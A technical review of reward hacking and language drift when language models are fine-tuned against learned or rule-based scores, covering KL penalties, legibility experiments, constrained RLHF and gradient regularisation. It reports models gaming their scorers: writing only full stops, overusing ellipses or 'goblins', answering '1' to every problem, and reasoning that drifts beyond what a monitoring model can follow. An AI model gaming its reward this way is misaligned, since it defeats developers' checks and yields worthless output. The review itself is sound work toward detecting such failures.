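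A combined loss limits how much the likelihood term can rise. If the combined loss is no higher at the end of training than at the start, the likelihood term has risen by at most λ times the gain in score. For a score between 0 and 1, that is at most λ nats. This limit is weak protection, since a model can write bad text most of the time even if its likelihood term rises by only a few nats.

### How high the price is

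The theorem about reward doesn't put a number on the loss. Suppose people answer a certain question correctly 60% of the time. A model can match the way people reason when they are right and the way they reason when they are wrong, and simply be right more often. Its drift then comes entirely from the change in how often it is right:

| Correct answers | Minimum drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 nats |
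| 90% | 0.3 nats |
| 99% | 1.2 nats |
| 99.9% | 2.1 nats |
| 99.99% | 3.0 nats |

The drift grows without bound as accuracy approaches 100%, but it grows slowly, and the reasoning stays fully legible. Even if people are right 1% of the time, a model that is right 99% of the time needs only 4.5 nats of drift across a whole response.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come from the answers alone, but argue that it still amounts to a change in language on problems that people usually get wrong. If the model kept producing the usual human reasoning but gave correct answers, the words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead produce the rare correct human reasoning more often, which wouldn't change what any word means. The theorem therefore doesn't show that capable models must become hard to read. Whether they would stay legible on problems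 that no person has ever solved correctly in writing remains an open question.

Much of the argument also applies to a learned scorer. The model with the highest score writes only the texts the scorer rates highest and gives zero probability to everything else that people write, so any limit on drift also lowers the best reachable proxy score. But while the developer really wants correct answers, a slightly lower proxy score may not matter. If the last few points come from the scorer's errors, the likelihood term is meant to keep the model from gaining them.

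Under the usual KL penalty, a model that always writes one text has a divergence of $\log(1/p)$, where $p > 0$ is the probability the reference model gives that text. This divergence can be large, but it is finite. Raising the limit on divergence therefore stops improving the best reachable score once the limit allows the model to always write the top-scoring text that is most probable under the reference model.

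### Legibility in practice

Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, using either human-written solutions or RLVR, with five random seeds for each method. To measure legibility, they cut each model's reasoning off at ten points and had three other small models guess the final answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

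| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Legibility of RLVR reasoning relative to supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

Accuracy before training counts a response as correct if its first or last answer is correct, because the base models often continued with new questions after answering. The last column sums the differences in matching guesses across the ten points. A negative number means RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy gave nearly the same result.

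Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its gain in reward came from learning to stop after the answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour, not when training brings out behaviour it already has. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on one dataset and a contrast between one model and two others. The supervised models also imitated standard GSM8K solutions, which the models doing the guessing may have found more familiar.

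The drift was mild. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog, less a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" but still reached the correct answer of $70. Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR from different random seeds were also worse at following one another's reasoning than the supervised models were, which suggests that each run drifted differently. If the same happens in larger models, a second model trained on the same task may not reliably monitor the first.

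No experiment in the paper tests whether limiting drift lowers reward. The closest evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. Its developers found that a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. Sullivan and Koller caution that bilingual people mix languages too, so the mixing may not be drift from human language.

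## Outputs that satisfy both terms and are still bad

A text can have a high score and a high probability under a language model, yet be useless to a reader. In each of the following experiments, at least one of the usual training statistics looked good, but another measurement showed the problem.

### Grammar without meaning

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) describes a translation game for two models. The sender translates a French image caption into English, and the receiver translates the sender's message into German. The receiver trains on the next-token loss for the correct German caption. The sender trains by policy gradient, with the receiver's log-probability for that caption as its score. Because the receiver is also training, the two models can settle on any private code that produces good German. The researchers measured how far the messages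 had moved from English by using human English captions of the same images, which the models don't train on.

To keep the messages English, Lee and colleagues added the log-probability of the message under a frozen language model to the score. In some runs they also added a grounding score, from a model that matches captions to pictures, for how well the message fitted the right image. These are the BLEU scores with a language model trained on Wikipedia:

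| What the sender's score includes | French to English | French to German through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German caption | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German caption and image | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German caption and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Training on the German caption alone raised German BLEU by 8 points and cut English BLEU by more than half. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket, the sender wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table table table table". When the score included the language model, it wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table". This is nearly grammatical, but both the message and the receiver's German left out the jacket's colour, which the garbled message had conveyed. Adding the image score produced a correct message.

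Lee and colleagues also checked how often a word in the human translation appeared in the sender's message, using held-out TED talks:

| Kind of word | German caption only | With language model | With language model and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |

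The language model restored the small grammatical words but barely improved nouns and verbs, and adjectives got worse. It also made the sender overuse common words. On the image captions, the number of different tokens fell from 2,867 before the game to 2,438. Quotation marks became far too frequent because they are common in the language model's training text but rare in captions.

The log-probability of the messages was slightly better without the image score than with it, so a developer who relied on log-probability would have chosen the worse system. But adding the image score raised English BLEU by only 1.1 to 2.0 points across four language models, which is similar to the variation between runs. Switching from a language model trained on Wikipedia to one trained on image captions helped more, raising English BLEU to 25.05 without any image score.

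The fluency score depends only on the message, so it can't penalize a fluent message for being wrong. Lee and colleagues give the example of a sentence about democracy, which is good English even when the sender is supposed to be describing two elephants and a lion. In one run, the sender used "punk" to mean "child" in 15 of the 35 captions that mentioned a child. The experiment didn't include a KL penalty toward the original French-to-English model. Such a penalty might have discouraged this usage, because that model takes the French into account and would rarely translate "enfant" as "punk".

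Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, tackled the same game without a language model or images. They repeatedly trained a copy of the sender on the task for a short time, then had the original imitate the copy's messages for a limited number of steps. They report that this preserved both grammar and meaning and improved the German, and suggest it worked because brief imitation passes on the regular parts of a language more easily than its odd inventions.

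### Repetition and low perplexity

Perplexity did not reflect the loss of meaning in the translation game, and it can also improve dramatically while the text degenerates. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses ELF, a relative of diffusion language models that turns random noise into a text of 1,024 tokens in four steps. The scorer was a frozen classifier that estimated the probability that a text supports the statement "This text is about science."

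The researchers fine-tuned ELF with two methods. Flow-GRPO is a policy gradient method with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. FAV-B estimates the direction of higher scores from random perturbations of the output. They compared both with their own method, NPO, which leaves ELF unchanged and trains a small network to choose its input noise.

| Model | Score | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Entropy |
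|---|---|---|---|
| Original ELF | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| FAV-B | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| NPO | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

Direct fine-tuning did very well on score and perplexity, but the late samples from Flow-GRPO contain only full stops, and those from FAV-B are almost entirely blank space.

The perplexity is low because repetition is easy to predict. The first few full stops in a row are surprising. After a hundred, another full stop is the obvious guess, and if GPT-2 gives each further one a probability of 90%, the perplexity of a long run approaches 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Ordinary prose has a much higher perplexity, because a writer with something new to say must sometimes use a word the reader couldn't have guessed.

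The entropy in the table measures how varied the tokens within one text are:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the text's tokens that are token $v$. A text that repeats a single token has an entropy of 0. The original model's entropy of 5.11 is equivalent to using about 166 different tokens equally often in each text, while Flow-GRPO's 0.33 corresponds to 1.4 tokens. If perplexity falls while entropy stays constant, the writing may have become more fluent. If both fall, the likely cause is repetition. Random words have high entropy and very high perplexity.

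The KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, but this is weak evidence against it. The researchers tried coefficients from 0 to 1 and chose settings by how well and how steadily the score rose, which led to 0.01 for the science topic. A larger coefficient might have kept the text readable at a lower score. Text with normal perplexity and entropy can also be badly written. One of NPO's samples contains the phrase "the journal Journal of Science Science", although the original model's writing was clumsy too.

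A small share of the outputs can also become repetitive while the average score improves. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) trained a German-to-English translation model on BLEURT with a KL penalty, raising its test-set BLEURT score from 63.9 to 65.5. On source texts longer than 180 tokens, however, the translations became steadily more repetitive. BLEURT didn't penalise this. Among translations of these long texts, those in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats averaged 42.7, compared with 42.3 for those with less than 20%. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were as repetitive as the first group. The problem persisted even with large KL coefficients.

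### Changing the answer and keeping the reasoning

A KL penalty adds up over tokens, so a change confined to a few tokens can incur only a small penalty even when it ruins the output. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in mathematics training without correct answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem. A solution earns one point if its final answer agrees with the most common one, and another point for putting the answer in the required format. This score comes from a vote rather than a learned scorer, but like many scorers it can be satisfied by a small part of the text.

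The training program penalises each token by

$$\phi(r_t) = r_t - \log r_t - 1, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

This is zero if the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. Its average over the trained model's own samples equals the KL divergence.

Suppose the model learns to answer "1" to everything. After a derivation that points to a different answer, the reference model might give "1" a probability of one in 100,000. If the trained model makes it nearly certain, the penalty for that token is about 10.5 nats. A mild change to the reasoning, where the trained model gives each token it writes twice the reference probability, adds a penalty of 0.19 nats per token. Ye and colleagues used β = 0.005 and allowed up to 3,072 tokens per response.

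| Change | Tokens affected | Total penalty | Penalty times β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer replaced by "1" | 1 | 10.5 nats | 0.05 |
| Short reasoning changed mildly | 300 | 58 nats | 0.29 |
| Long reasoning changed mildly | 3,000 | 579 nats | 2.90 |

The vote depends only on the answer, so the model can earn the point without changing its reasoning, and changing the reasoning would add to the penalty. Ye and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushes the model to change its answer rather than its reasoning.

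Their argument compares changing the answer with changing the whole solution, but leaves out an option that requires less divergence from the reference model. If one in a hundred of the reference model's solutions to a problem ends in "1", the trained model could write only solutions of that kind, with a divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The argument therefore doesn't prove that only the answer will change. The measurements are stronger evidence. During training, divergence rose sharply on answer tokens and much more slowly on reasoning tokens.

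In the run that Ye and colleagues examined most closely, which used the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 out of 2 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every problem, which was correct for about 2.4% of them. In one printed solution, the model correctly finds that a graph has vertical asymptotes at −2/3 and −1 and adds them to get −5/3, but then gives 1 as its final answer. A reader who checked only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. The theorems of Sullivan and Koller concern the opposite case, in which the answer is right but the reasoning drifts.

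The overall KL divergence stayed low during this collapse. A change of 10.5 nats over a 500-token response is only 0.02 nats per token, which looks negligible on a chart. The number of different answers in each batch fell toward one, which was a much clearer warning.

Ye and colleagues blocked all gradients at the answer tokens, so the vote could improve only through changes to the reasoning. Training stayed stable for ten passes through the data, and accuracy across nine benchmarks averaged 35.2%, compared with 35.6% for training on the correct answers. Letting through a quarter of the score's gradient was also safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. This solution requires knowing in advance which tokens the model will exploit, which is easy for a boxed answer but much harder for an essay.

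### Features that a scorer rewards by mistake

Sometimes the model exploits a word or punctuation mark that happened to accompany good ratings in the scorer's training data. Pang and colleagues built a small version of this problem using Sudoku grids written as sequences of 81 numbers. The model received the beginning of a valid grid and had to complete it, and a classifier estimated the probability that the result was valid.

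They trained the classifier on a million grids. Of these, 500 were invalid but labelled as valid, and they were the only grids that ended in 7. The classifier was right on 99.3% of test examples, but it accepted all of 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7. Training the model to raise the classifier's score, with a KL penalty, brought the average score above 0.8. About 85% of the completions then ended in 7, and fewer than 15% were valid. A model trained only to imitate the same positive examples, including the mislabelled ones, had produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The researchers had chosen the KL coefficient that gave the highest score, so the classifier's error also affected the strength of the penalty.

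The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English. The scorer predicted, for each token, whether a professional would mark it as part of an error. In its training data, 98.3% of ellipses were free of errors, mostly because an ellipsis is rarely what's wrong with a translation. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose to more than three quarters. BLEU never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before score training.

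The penalty was too weak to stop the model from adding ellipses because the score was a sum over tokens. If the reference model gives an ellipsis a probability of 1% at some point and the trained model always writes one there, the penalty, with a weight of 0.1, is 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46 points. The extra ellipsis adds nearly 1 point to the score.

In another run, the model favoured the word "conduct". It rewrote a sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus to say that they "have been able to conduct the evidence in the dissemination of the virus", which sounds like official English but makes no sense. In a third run, it favoured "in accordance with". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning such words one by one would only lead the model to others that are harder to spot.

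A model can also exploit gaps in the learned score's training data. One summariser was trained using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to a group of news articles. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens. After training, over 90% of the summariser's outputs had at most two tokens, which is too little text to contradict the articles.

Commercial chatbots have had similar trouble. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that OpenAI compared training outputs with and without goblins or gremlins, and found that one reward signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned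 them than to otherwise similar answers. Goblin mentions also spread beyond the Nerdy personality.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had started training, and employees noticed how often it mentioned goblins as soon as they began testing it. A sentence that compares a software bug to a goblin is fluent and may be charming, so the fault shows only when someone counts the goblins across many answers.

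Process reward models, which rate the steps of a solution instead of just its answer, have not solved the problem. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), training against one such model, Skywork-1.5B, raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. When the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing their reasoning, the reward dropped, which suggested that nearly half of the improvement came from style. The low accuracy suggests that the rest didn't come from learning to solve the problems either. When Ye and colleagues trained against three other process reward models, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within roughly 40 training steps.

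### What to measure besides score and perplexity

Most of these faults are easy to detect with the right measurement, and several of the measurements take almost no compute. They are most useful when compared with the same measurements of the reference model's outputs on the same prompts, since a normal value depends on the task.

- Entropy within each text, plotted beside perplexity, reveals repetition. It needs checking separately for long outputs, where Pang and colleagues found the problem.
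- The share of prompts that receive the same output, or the same final answer, reveals a stock response. Entropy within each text can miss this, because a stock sentence such as BLEURT's hotel review may contain perfectly varied words.
- A list of the words whose frequency has risen most since training began would have revealed the ellipses, the quotation marks and the goblins, without anyone having to guess the feature beforehand. Average length belongs on the same list, because of the two-token summaries.
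- The KL divergence at each position shows whether the change is concentrated in an opening or a final answer. An average over the whole text can conceal this, as it would for the copied openings in the summaries of Ziegler and colleagues.
- A second scorer, with different training data and preferably a different underlying model, can show whether an improvement is specific to the first. Rescoring a rephrased text tests whether the first scorer is responding to style.

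People still have to read the outputs alongside the source or question. It would be hard to tell from automatic statistics that "punk" means "child". In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), which used a language model's answers to questions about each solution as the reward, accuracy collapsed late in training while the reward kept rising. Reading the solutions showed that the reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem.

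Reading outputs doesn't have to take long if they are sampled at random. If a fault affects 5% of outputs, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. For a fault that affects 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. The reader also has to recognise the fault, which is harder for a habit like the goblins, where any single example looks fine.

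## Setting the weight and protecting the scorer's accuracy

Developers can use measurements like these to detect that a run has gone wrong, but to prevent it they have to choose the score's weight before knowing where the scorer's errors are. The simplest way to choose is to train several models with different weights and ask people which model is best. Other methods adjust the weight during training, replace it with a limit, or try to keep the scorer accurate so that the exact weight matters less.

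### Fixed weights

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's KL coefficient by trial. An appendix to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compares human ratings of models trained with different coefficients. Ratings were poor at 0 and 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. OpenAI used 0.02, which makes λ 50. At a coefficient of 2, λ is 0.5, so one point of score offsets only half a nat of divergence and the model can hardly change.

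The best coefficient for one project is a poor guide to the next. Ackermann and colleagues tried coefficients from 0.03 to 0.15 when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to follow instructions. The best was 0.1, which is 5 to 10 times InstructGPT's best values. Reward models score on different scales, so a developer who trains a new one may have to repeat the search. Each value tried requires another training run and evaluation.

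### A controller for the divergence

Even a fixed coefficient doesn't fix the outcome. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let the program adjust β:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right)$$

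$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

The first line computes how far the divergence is from its target, as a fraction of the target. The clip function limits this value to between −0.2 and 0.2, so one unusual batch can't change β much. The second line raises β when the divergence is too high and lowers it when it is too low.

Suppose the target is 8 nats, the measured divergence is 10 nats and β is 0.1. The relative error is 2/8, or 0.25, which the clip reduces to 0.2. β then rises to 0.1 × 1.02 = 0.102. If the divergence were 7.2 nats, the error would be −0.1 and β would fall to 0.099. No update changes β by more than 2%, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates, a small fraction of a full run, which had about 1,950 batches in the story-writing tasks.

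The controller makes runs comparable, but the developer still has to choose the target divergence. A target of 8 nats is easier to interpret than a coefficient of 0.1, but it isn't necessarily safer, because the divergence at which true quality peaks depends on the scorer and the training method.

### A separate weight for each example

In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write sensational headlines for Chinese news, setting the weight separately for each training example. Their scorer was a small classifier that learned to tell headlines with many reader comments from plainer ones written by a summarisation model. It agreed with human judgments on only 65 of 100 test headlines, where guessing would give about 50. Training for a high score produced a headline that ended, in English, "this message message pity introduction". The classifier scored that headline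 0.99996 out of 1.

Their solution was to let the score of the human-written headline, $s(y^*)$, set the balance:

$$L = s(y^*)\, L_{\text{NLL}} + \big(1 - s(y^*)\big)\, L_{\text{score}}$$

The model mostly imitates human headlines that are already sensational. Imitating a dull headline would teach the wrong style, so the score term counts for more in those examples. A headline with a score of 0.9 gives λ = 0.11, while one with a score of 0.1 gives λ = 9. Most headlines in the training data had very low scores, and the score term received 76% of the weight on average. This produced a few unnatural phrases, so the researchers removed every example whose headline scored below 0.1, which in effect limited λ to 9.

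Ten people then judged headlines for 50 articles:

| Training | Judged sensational | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Likelihood and score, equal weights | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Weight set by each headline | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| Human-written headlines | 57.8% | 80.6% |

The per-example weight made headlines more sensational without measurably reducing fluency. Since the fixed mix used only one ratio, some of the gain may come from a different average weight. The judges also weren't asked whether the headlines were true, although inaccuracy is an obvious risk with this style. The same unreliable classifier supplied both the score and the weight, so an error could affect an example twice.

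### Limits instead of weights

A weight sets the trade-off between two quantities that have no natural common unit, so developers often find it easier to state a requirement, such as an average score of at least 2. Training then aims to keep the model as close as possible to the reference model while meeting that requirement.

The usual way to solve such a problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that the program adjusts according to how well the model meets the limit. It works like a price that rises during a shortage and falls during a surplus. For a required average score $b$, the program looks for

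$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\big(b - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and updating λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard rule, which raises the multiplier λ when the average score is below the required $b$ and lowers it when the score is above $b$, but never below zero. If $b$ is 2, the average score is 1.6 and the step size is 0.5, then λ rises by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the score later reaches 2.3, λ falls by 0.15. If the model meets a requirement without being trained toward it, that requirement's multiplier ends up at zero.

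The limit is useful because the developer can choose a level of the score and the program finds the weight that achieves it. At any fixed λ, the combined loss and its optimal model are the same as before, so the limit doesn't give a better trade-off between score and divergence.

### Stopping each score where it stops being useful

Limits can also prevent a model from raising a score too far. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations using two scores. METEOR compared the reply's wording with a human reply, and a classifier checked whether both replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. They used the average of several other automatic measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

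They first trained models on one score at a time, with no KL penalty, and recorded the score at which the quality measure peaked, which they call a proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results to find the best pair of values, since the two scores affect each other. This pair differed from the two separate proxy points and worked better as limits.

The researchers then compared several ways of using the limits:

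- Minimise divergence while each score is at least at its proxy point.
- Minimise divergence while each score is exactly at its proxy point.
- Maximise the scores while neither exceeds its proxy point and the divergence stays under a limit.

The first two gave the best quality, ahead of ordinary PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers gave PPO the same number of preliminary runs. Exact targets did slightly better by the end. With a minimum, the purpose score kept rising past its proxy point. With an exact target, the multiplier can become negative and push the score back down. Maximising under a cap was unstable. When training lasted three times as long, exact targets also held up better than fixed weights, which the researchers had tuned for the shorter run.

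The limits had to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality rise faster at first but level off sooner. When they were 10% too high, the divergence effectively had no influence on training, and the program over-optimised the scores. That margin is narrow for a developer who can't measure true quality well. Moskovitz and colleagues also searched for the limits during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still required repeated access to the quality measure. All these results come from one small model and one task with two scores, so it isn't clear how well the method works with a modern reward model.

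### L3Ms

*L3Ms* (Dhillon, Shi and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to minimise next-token loss on examples of a task while keeping the average of each of several scores at or above a minimum. Imitation and score training happen together, and the method uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. In one comparison, models trained with different length limits answered the same biology question. One gave a bare list of four molecules, and the other explained what each molecule does.

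In their experience, training with Lagrange multipliers was extremely sensitive to the learning rate. They use a logarithmic barrier instead, which is a penalty that grows as a score approaches its limit. With one score, the barrier gives it an effective weight of

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu}{\max(\text{score} - b,\; \mu^2)}$$

where $b$ is the required score and μ is a setting that the program gradually lowers during training. The weight depends on how close the model is to the limit:

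| Average score | λ at μ = 0.1 | λ at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point above the limit | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 points above | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 points above | 10 | 1 |
| Below the limit | 10 | 100 |

Early in training, the score has a moderate influence everywhere. Later, it has almost no influence while the model comfortably meets the requirement, and a very strong influence if the model falls short. Dhillon and colleagues report that barriers and multipliers both satisfied the limits, but barriers had a lower task loss. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees convergence for a large language model.

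These limits apply to averages, so a model can meet them and still fail badly on rare answers. If a chatbot must average at least 1 on a safety score, it can score 1.5 on 95% of its answers and −8 on the other 5%, and still pass with an average of about 1.03. A developer can instead score each answer 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so that the limit sets the share of answers that must pass.

Another weakness of the guarantees for Lagrange multipliers is that they typically describe the average of the models from many training steps, whereas a developer releases a single model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) raises this objection and points out that a large model's parameters can't be averaged this way. It proposes a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost exceeds its threshold. This avoids the changing multiplier, but someone again has to choose a weight.

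A limit on a learned score is also only as reliable as the scorer. A minimum score removes the pressure to raise the score far beyond what the developer needs, but the model can still reach the minimum by exploiting an error in the scorer.

### Moving the reference model

A KL penalty eventually stops a model from learning, because at the optimum every output has the same penalised score. A reference reset restarts learning by making the current model the new reference model. This returns the divergence to zero, so each output's penalised score again equals its raw score.

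Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability and one scores a point higher. At β = 0.5, the optimum makes the higher-scoring answer $e^2$ times as likely as the other, or 88% of the total. If the reference model is then reset to this optimum, training again with the same β multiplies the ratio by another $e^2$ and raises the share to 98%. The same is true if the answer scores higher only because the scorer overrates it, and after the reset, keeping that flaw no longer incurs a penalty.

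Ackermann and colleagues recount that researchers proposed resets in 2025 for long training runs on reasoning, where the KL penalty had grown large enough to overwhelm the reward. Their own comparison suggests that resets do more than reduce this penalty, which a smaller β would also do. Five rounds with resets and the equivalent single run had similar proxy scores, but the gold score was considerably higher with resets.

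In the run with resets, the norm (overall size) of the gradient jumped at the start of each round while the score rose quickly. After the score levelled off, the gradient norm fell, and the reward model's loss fell on comparisons between the language model's current outputs, labelled by the gold scorer. The reward model was so more accurate on those outputs by the end of the round. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold score and divergence, but took many more steps.

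Resets changed DPO's win rate by less than 2 points in either direction. The researchers suggest the effect was small because DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Penalising the gradient

If a small gradient accompanies an accurate reward model, a program could aim for a small gradient directly. Ackermann and colleagues call this gradient regularisation. In place of the KL penalty, the program maximises

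$$J(\theta) - \kappa\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2, \qquad J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]$$

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Their argument for it has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters hardly affect the average score.
2. At a flat maximum, similar outputs tend to get similar scores.
3. If similar outputs really are similar in quality, a large difference between their scores must be an error. Avoiding such differences therefore avoids some of the scorer's errors.

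The third step comes with a lower bound. Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled outputs are close together but differ in score by more than $K$, and suppose that their true difference is at most $D$, which is smaller than $K$. The reward model's loss then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(D)\big)^2\, P$$

With $K$ = 3 and $D$ = 0.5, the reward model predicts a preference probability of at least 95% where the true probability is at most 62%. If this happens for a tenth of the pairs, the excess loss is at least 0.02 nats.

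The proof of the second step assumes that an output is a point in a continuous space, with normally distributed noise around an average. But text is a sequence of separate tokens, and there's no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. The assumption about quality is also doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong.

A scorer can also be wrong in a flat region. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a low gradient norm would then be misleading and that their method might encourage reward hacking, though they know of no scorer with this fault. A general bias toward long answers seems a plausible candidate, since adding a sentence to an already long answer may barely change its score.

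The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the first. Both calculations use the same sampled outputs, so the correction adds little time. In one set of runs, generating the outputs took 7.4 seconds per step, and the correction lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

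### Results for gradient regularisation

On the instruction-following task, gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at every model size:

| Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

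For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran the whole process three times, each time with a new starting model and reward model:

| Run | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.1% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 42.4% | 40.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best with the weaker reward models, and resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. But each method's win rate varied by 12 to 20 points between runs, while the methods never differed by more than 6 points within a run. A better starting model and reward model may therefore matter more than the choice of penalty.

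Gradient regularisation also had the highest accuracy on GSM8K, where the language-model judge had 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers didn't test resets there:

| Checker and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
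| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The advantage was greatest with the language-model judge, the checker that models can most easily exploit. Without a penalty, the gradient norm rose as the smaller model began to exploit the judge, so a rising norm may be a warning sign. Training with gradient regularisation and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge reached about the same accuracy as unpenalised training with a 4-billion-parameter judge, in roughly the same time.

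Gradient regularisation also helped with rule-based rewards. The reward on GSM8K included points for following a required format, and unpenalised training put too much emphasis on these easy points. On the harder MATH problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.6% with gradient regularisation and 54.8% without. In the categories where the starting model had solved fewer than 20% of the problems, unpenalised training raised accuracy from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy then fell to 14.3%. With gradient regularisation, it ended at 16.2%.

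These comparisons put the KL penalty at somewhat of a disadvantage. For the mathematics runs, the researchers took the strength of both penalties from earlier experiments, but they tried a second, higher learning rate only for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty. On the Reddit summaries, gradient regularisation reached at most 58.4% in a side experiment with Pythia-1B, below the 62.2% for a KL penalty in the main experiment. The side experiment used one seed per setting and may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that gradient regularisation is always better.

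### Keeping to text the scorer knows

A KL penalty keeps outputs near the reference model, but not necessarily where the scorer is accurate. A reward model may have been trained on good answers that the reference model seldom produces. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* therefore trains one network both to score text and to predict the next token in the reward model's training data. The method assigns the lowest possible value to tokens with no support in that data. Supported tokens keep their usual value, however far they move the model from the reference model.

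The paper tests the idea behind this by comparing the reward model's preferences with a gold scorer's. They agreed 75.9% of the time on answers with only supported tokens, but only 58.1% on answers with at least one unsupported token. Answers with unsupported tokens became more common as training continued.

The method needs a probability cut-off in practice, because a language model gives every token some probability. It also can't correct errors that the scorer learned from familiar text. For example, Pang and colleagues' translation model overused ellipses, but a rule against unfamiliar tokens wouldn't have prevented this because ellipses were common in their scorer's training data.

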